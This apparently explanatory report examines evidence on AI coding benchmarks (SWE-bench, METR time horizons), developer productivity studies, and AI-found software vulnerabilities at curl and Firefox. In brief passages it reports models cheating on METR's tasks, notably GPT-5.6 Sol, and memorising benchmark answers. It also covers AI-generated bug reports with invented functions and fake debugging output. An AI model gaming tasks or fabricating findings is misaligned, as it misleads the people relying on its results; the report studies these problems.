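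In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a detail of the solution that the description never mentioned. One problem asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original developer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests checked all three.

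Faults like these make scores too low. If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the end of 2025 was about three points below that limit, which could explain why it was lower than forecasters had expected.

Some models did solve faulty problems, though, in a way that suggests other scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, so its training data evidently contained information about the real fix.

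OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original problems or solutions. Gemini gave the exact code change for one problem when it had only the problem's ID.

After an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI concluded that higher scores "increasingly reflect" how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The audit is good evidence that models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might have been able to write it without having seen it.

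OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the problems as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The company had been reporting its own models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, so it had little to gain from this finding.

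Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make it too easy. The engineers thought overly lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, while the agents thought so for 4.1%. Such tests can give a model credit for a feature that only partly works.

The top score on SWE-bench Pro is itself a sign that something is wrong. If 30% of the problems were impossible to solve fairly, no model should score above 70%, but one scored 80.3%. At least a tenth of the problems must therefore be both broken and solved, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or remembered answers. (OpenAI found some evidence of remembered answers here too, but much less than for SWE-bench Verified.)

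Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a flawed benchmark can produce a score that looks right. Suppose a model can properly fix 70 out of 100 issues. Strict tests reject 12 of its good fixes, lenient tests accept 5 bad ones, and it has memorized the answers to 7 problems it couldn't otherwise solve. It still scores 70, but a company using it on private code wouldn't benefit from the 7 memorized answers and would have to find the bad fixes itself.

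### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score also doesn't show how large a job a model can do. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. For some tasks it uses an estimate.
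2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check the suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The logarithm means that going from four minutes to eight counts as much as going from four hours to eight.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

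The curve has a simple form if one writes it in terms of odds:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's old set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^*b* = 4 and *b* ≈ 0.585. With that value, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The same value of *b* also gives the horizon for any other success rate.

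| Chance of success | Odds | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds |

A company that could tolerate one failure in ten should therefore have planned around seven-minute tasks, rather than the nearly five-hour tasks in the headlines. But METR did not measure the figures in the last two rows, which are calculated from the shape of the curve. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

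There is also evidence that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have been only slightly more reliable on seven-minute tasks than on 27-minute ones, and its true 90% horizon could be far from seven minutes.

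Time horizons are easy to misread in other ways. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be, but an employee who knew the code might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

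METR's tasks have clear instructions and software can score them, so the method has the same weakness as SWE-bench. In its study of maintainers, METR calculated horizons for the SWE-bench problems twice, once using the automated tests and once using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
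| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the automated tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The exact numbers are uncertain because SWE-bench gives human times only in broad bands, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour", and has few long tasks. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, not about how fast the horizon is growing by either measure.

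### Why recent time horizons are unreliable

METR's set of tasks has not kept up with the models. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as "nearly saturated". METR now warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

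Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, shows how wide the error ranges have become. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours. The estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few lucky or unlucky results on these can change the estimate a lot.

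The calculation can also change after publication. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. Before the correction, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which is why some articles still give that figure.

The new tasks and the correction also changed Claude Opus 4.5's figures. Its 50% horizon is almost the same as before, at 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes to 49. Repeating the earlier calculation with these numbers gives a 90% horizon of about 17 minutes instead of 7, although the model has not changed. Anyone who compares 80% horizons should check that they come from the same set of tasks and the same version of the analysis.

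Cheating has become a bigger problem than either of these. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often that it couldn't give a reliable horizon. Metavert lists the three possible results:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if one leaves out the attempts that involved cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 19 months of progress at METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days. For someone who wants the work done, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a cheating agent hasn't delivered what they asked for. But this could understate how well the model would do if it couldn't cheat. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating is also a problem, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. METR doesn't consider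 any of the three numbers robust.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits these figures to another outlet, The Information, so they deserve less weight than METR's own tables.

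The same update found much weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, but they have no such automatic check for the quality of a research idea.

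### What a higher score still shows

A large gain on a benchmark is good evidence that a model has improved at that kind of task, if the answers weren't in its training data and the harness stayed the same. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the longest time horizon whether its work was judged by the tests or by the maintainers. A small gain near the top of a faulty benchmark is much weaker evidence, as GPT-5.2's 31 "almost impossible" solutions show.

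Newer models still seem to have a gap between scores and useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But Epoch AI is a research organisation, so we can't infer from this how often a software project would accept the models' code.

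Some critics go further and argue that the gap is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites data on tasks inside OpenAI, where the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam blames benchmarks for favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The data seriously challenge forecasts that extend METR's trend, but they may have another explanation. People tend to give better models harder and vaguer work, so the success rate can stay flat even as the models improve. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

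A good test of usefulness would combine fixed tasks with real reviewers. Maintainers from a few dozen projects could contribute 180 new, unresolved issues, and the organisers would randomly assign each one to an AI agent or a human developer. Both could run the project's checks and revise their work after two rounds of comments, and the reviewers wouldn't know who had written what. The organisers would count how many patches the projects merged, how long the maintainers spent on each patch (including those they rejected), and how many merged patches they had to undo within three months. With 90 issues on each side, a true difference between 70% and 50% acceptance would produce a statistically significant result about four times in five.

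The two sides should write down their predictions before the test starts. If the agents' main problems are untidy code and a lack of feedback, as METR suspects of many of the failures in its study, their acceptance rate should come close to the developers' after a round or two of comments. If patches that pass the tests often have deeper faults, the gap should remain, and maintainers should have to undo more of the agents' patches later. Giving the same issues to an older model would show whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark leads to more accepted code. Finding out whether developers get more done with the agent would require a separate productivity trial.

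## How much faster does AI make software development?

AI coding tools now help many developers write far more code and complete more pull requests, but the increase in finished software seems much smaller. Published estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a 13-fold speedup. They differ partly because the tools changed quickly and partly because researchers measured different things, from the time one task takes to the number of programs released.

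Some studies report a change in time and others a change in speed, and the percentages are not interchangeable. A developer who needs 18% less time for a task works 1.22 times as fast (1 / 0.82), and one who needs 19% more time works 0.84 times as fast.

### Randomised trials

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. They listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI where they expected it to help most, and it would have looked more useful than it was.

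*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments, in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. These results and METR's could both be right, because people who know a project well can often make a change quickly without help, but lose that advantage on an isolated task. METR's trial was good evidence about experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about beginners or new projects.

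METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part the first time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

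Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a small slowdown or a speedup. At the optimistic end of their interval, the returning developers would be about 1.6 times as fast with AI.

METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

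In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 75% on the other two, so the total falls from 40 hours to 32.4, a saving of 19%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5%.

The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the trial probably understates the speedup, but considers it very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

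In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. Across all the published data, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were similar to these higher figures. But the missing tasks could have larger savings than any in the data, such as the 90% saved when a task is cut from 20 hours to two.

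### What developers report

Surveys can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

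The increase in speed can differ from the increase in value because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 10% of the working week and AI doesn't help with the rest, the same week's work would have taken (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks without AI. But few academics would have spent three weeks on a website, so the work isn't 3.9 times as valuable.

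Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

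The survey also asked people to estimate their gain in March 2025, and the median answer was 1.3 times. The developers in METR's first trial gave a similar estimate, but they were actually working 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it. If people exaggerated by the same factor in March 2026, the doubling they reported would be a gain of about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether they did. They may have become better judges with experience, or the developers in the trial may have been unusually bad ones.

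### Estimates from records of the work

METR has also tried to estimate uplift without an experiment. It used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR had an AI model estimate, from summaries of the transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. It divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message. The ratios for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

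METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on how much more the staff achieved. For 34 pieces of work, the model's time estimates were usually longer than human ones. The transcripts also contain work that nobody would have done by hand, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests from one person. The bound is soft because staff also used AI outside Claude Code and might have gained even more there.

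People also spend part of the day on work other than coding. METR's example is a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the day contains 20 hours' worth of work, an overall uplift of 2.5. But this treats all the extra code as equally useful. If the researcher needs an hour of meetings for all code that would take an hour by hand, AI only shortens the usual day's work from eight hours to five, an uplift of 1.6.

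The staff member with the largest gain ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so they may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents together. But people may also give the extra agents their less valuable tasks.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken an engineer without AI. Epoch AI then counted the days on which one of 41 core contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of work. These days made up 2% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later.

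The starting figure of 2% is only about two days out of 101. In the next two quarters the share was 1% or less, and nearly all of the rise came in 2026. The three models' estimates of how long the work would take also differed widely. For the median pull request, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch AI calls its results an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The rise is better evidence than the level, since a model that consistently overestimates would inflate the figures for every quarter. But if AI-written code looks more laborious than it is, some of the rise may not be real either. The contributors were also building an AI coding tool, so they were probably better at using one than most engineers are.

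### What a share of code leaves out

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, the same measure Dario Amodei used in his 90% prediction. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's figure for October 2024, when AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was writing a similar share of new Python functions in the US, about 29%, by the end of 2024. They used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits.

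The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster anyone is working. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI takes over all of it and does it instantly. AI's share of the code is now 100%, but the rest of the job still takes 70% of a week, so the engineer can be at most 1.43 times as fast. If checking the AI's code uses up half the time saved, that figure falls to 1.18.

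Output can also keep rising after AI's share of the code has little room left to grow. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses Anthropic's figures in a July 2026 note. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing more than half of the company's code, contributors were merging 2.5 times as many lines per person per day as in 2021–2024. This rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Output per person more than tripled over those two quarters, while AI's share could not have doubled.

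### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa's note asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working overall if they produce eight times as much code. He stresses that the answer is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree. In his simplest model, AI helps with coding and nothing else:

uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of working time spent coding before AI)

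Kwa sets the share at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83. A share of 0.3 would give 1.87, and 0.7 would give 4.29. In this model the researchers are more than twice as fast only if they used to spend over a third of their time coding, because 8^(1/3) is 2.

The formula also assumes that extra code can moderately compensate for less of everything else, such as planning experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the simple model. A lower value means code is of little use without the other work, and a higher value means code can easily replace that work. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply in each case.

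| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If code can replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The effects cancel almost perfectly when code output has risen about 7.4 times (*e*²), which is close to 8.

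The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

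Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that much of the new code might also be nearly worthless, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa still thinks the researchers are probably more than twice as fast, with 2.5 as his central estimate. His model's answer depends mainly on how much of the code is useful, which the public line counts don't show. Anthropic could at least partly resolve this with its internal data.

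In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because AI research also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't increase. He cites Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggested rule that the pace of progress depends on researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. Under that rule, researchers who are 2.83 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77.

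### More pull requests at one company

A study by He and colleagues used the internal records of a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave staff 12 months to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

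AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as the new target. Their main estimate is that by April 2026, AI use had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

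The estimate depends on the method. Two methods that compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using AI found average gains of about 14% and 18% over the whole period, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think these methods are too strict because they count part of the sharp, AI-driven rise in early 2026 as a general change over time. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

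Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. This may explain part of the conflict between earlier studies, since a short trial would measure only the initial gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but in older projects the increase was only 12% and not statistically significant. METR's first trial also involved developers working on established projects.

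Developers don't seem to have inflated their pull request counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the easiest way to game that measure when it becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, although AI's tendency to write longer code may account for some of that growth. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

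The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so it relied more on AI to check the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later, which is a concern because maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

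AI code review may not make the volume of reviews easier to handle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used it had no less difficulty than those who didn't. But developers may turn to AI review when they are already overwhelmed, so this doesn't prove that the tools are useless.

He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. The company paid for AI tools without limits, had many new projects and pushed its staff hard to use AI. A company with a tight budget and twenty-year-old code should expect a smaller gain.

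### Much more code, slightly more software

A merged pull request is only a step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains carry through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They paired each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the effects after 21 to 30 weeks for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents such as Claude Code, which write and edit code alongside the developer.

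| Output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues also studied autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision. Their headline result adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool, giving a 180% increase in commits but only a 30% increase in releases. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because autonomous agents can't release software themselves and so count only towards commits. Without them, the increase in commits is about 140%.

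The increase in commits is also an average of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Total work therefore rose by much less than this average.

Developers may also start using AI just when they begin a busy project, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't rely on AI. Those developers' commits were still up 23% after several months. Timing could therefore explain some, but not most, of the 109% increase with interactive agents.

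The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. With better models, they may shrink less. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice, because developers at their company were using AI more and more as the models improved.

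App stores are another place to look for finished software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even with few users.

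Public coding activity has also risen more widely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports increases in new software packages and in activity on GitHub, where more than a million public files now contain instructions for coding agents. It cautions that these counts don't show how much usable software people produced or whether agents caused the rise.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that developers who use the coding agents of 2025 and early 2026 produce more code and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found this among public GitHub users, and He and colleagues, using different methods, found it inside a company. The gain is probably largest in new projects and among heavy users. Autocomplete had a much smaller effect on pull requests.

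It is less certain that AI helps experienced developers finish a given task faster in a large, old project. Early-2025 tools slowed them down in METR's trial, and late-2025 tools probably sped them up, but the data don't show by how much. A manager who hears that AI has tripled an engineer's speed should ask whether the engineer measured it and whether the extra work was worth doing.

Anthropic's researchers may well be twice as productive as they were before AI, but that claim depends on assumptions about the value of their code that outsiders can't check. Even if the claim is true, it would be weak evidence about ordinary companies, whose engineers have less practice with the tools and less money to spend on them.

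There is little evidence so far that the public is getting much more software it wants to use. Releases rose modestly among users of interactive agents, and app stores have more new apps, but use of new apps hasn't risen. These studies can't rule out a larger effect from the latest agents, because their data on people's work end by June 2026.

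## Do AI systems find real security flaws in software?

AI systems now find real vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed, even in software that people have been checking for decades. In curl, a project with an unusually detailed public record, nearly all of these flaws have been minor. Anthropic says its models have found thousands of serious flaws elsewhere, but maintainers have fixed only a small fraction so far.

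A company that says its model "found 1,000 vulnerabilities" may mean only that the model reported them. Several more things have to happen before the reports make anyone safer:

1. The maintainers confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. If not, it is a false alarm or an ordinary bug.
2. The flaw is new, so the model can't have remembered it from its training data.
3. It is severe enough to matter.
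4. Somebody shows that an exploit works. (Many flaws are worth fixing without this, but a working exploit settles arguments about the danger.)
5. The maintainers release a fix and users install it.
6. The benefit justifies the cost, including the time people spend on false alarms.

### The record at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that there are 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, publishes what happens to the security reports it receives. He is a useful witness because he doesn't work for an AI company and has both ridiculed AI-written reports and praised them.

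In April 2019, the curl project began paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities. Of the first 477 reports, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, and by July about a fifth of the year's reports were what Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, calls "AI slop". He ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports, as he explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

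Some of the slop was convincing. In May 2025 somebody reported an attack on curl and included a demonstration and debugging output. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the report described a function that did not exist, and the debugging output was fake.

Three or four people reviewed each report, and each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If only one report in 20 is a real vulnerability, the team spends at least 28 hours on the other 19. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have spent about eight hours on other reports for each real vulnerability.

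In August 2025, while curl was still receiving a lot of AI slop, it got its first accurate report that seemed to come from AI. The report was from Big Sleep, a Google team whose AI agent searches for unknown vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers confirmed the flaw, though Stenberg (2025) noted in *A new breed of analyzers* that he couldn't tell how much of the work people had done. The next month, a security researcher named Joshua Rogers sent curl more than 200 possible problems that he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code scanner. The developers made about 50 fixes as a result, mostly to small mistakes.

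By April 2026 slop was no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that curl was receiving submissions at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, up from about 12 a year around 2024.

Nearly all of the flaws were of low or medium severity. The exception, curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, was one of the 22 that Stenberg announced in October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). He didn't say at the time who had found it, but he later wrote that every report in recent months had involved AI.

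Anthropic's models have scanned curl at least twice. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts on the flaws that Anthropic's tools flagged as vulnerabilities and on the early reports from people hoping for a reward.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward programme, 2019–2024 (477) | 73 | 92 | 311 |
| Scan with Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 (5) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
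| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45) | 5 | 36 | 4 |

(One of the 477 reports was still under review.)

OSS Scanner is a service that checks important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg called its reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities. One report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. By then curl had become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so the scanner might have scored better under the old standard.

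### Better models or better users?

In 2025 the person using the tool made a large difference. The curl project was receiving reports of invented flaws from some people and real ones from others. In *Retrospective*, Rogers describes testing most of the AI security scanners on the market, both on code with known flaws and on open-source projects. *AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen, credits him with using the scanners "the right way". The scanners also had an advantage over older analysers because they could read all of the code. Older analysers need a working build of the program, and nobody can build curl in every possible combination, so parts of its code had hardly been checked.

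The end of the rewards makes 2025 and 2026 harder to compare. It probably drove away people who sent in whatever a chatbot told them, and reports did drop sharply at first. That could explain why the slop disappeared, but not why curl then received more good reports than ever. When Stenberg asked informally, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same change.

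By autumn 2026 many reporters were having AI write even the explanation, and the reports were still mostly accurate. This suggests that better models and tools account for most of the improvement since 2025, and that finding a real flaw now takes less skill. Judging a flaw's importance is still difficult. Stenberg says AI models and human reporters are both bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

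### Planted flaws and real ones

When organisers plant flaws in software for a contest, they can count how many each system missed, which isn't possible in searches of real software. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help, and rival teams could gain an advantage by breaking the repairs.

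Stenberg looked up the six flaws that the organisers had added to curl, one of the programs in the contest, and found them "rather straight forward". Three were nearly the same mistake, each in a feature invented for the contest. A high score on these flaws would be weak evidence that a system can find a subtle flaw in old code. He suspected that the systems' main difficulty was the many other problems, real and imagined, that they would have reported at the same time.

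Anthropic's work on Mozilla's Firefox browser is a better test of whether a model can find real flaws without false alarms. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and that every one proved real. If the 112 are typical, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

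The rate was so low partly because the bugs were errors in how a program uses memory. A standard tool can detect these errors automatically when they occur, so the researchers could discard false alarms before Mozilla saw them. The May scan of curl found no memory errors. People had to judge the kinds of problems it did report, and three out of five were false alarms. A company told that a model "never raises false alarms" should ask whether the same automatic check would work on its own code.

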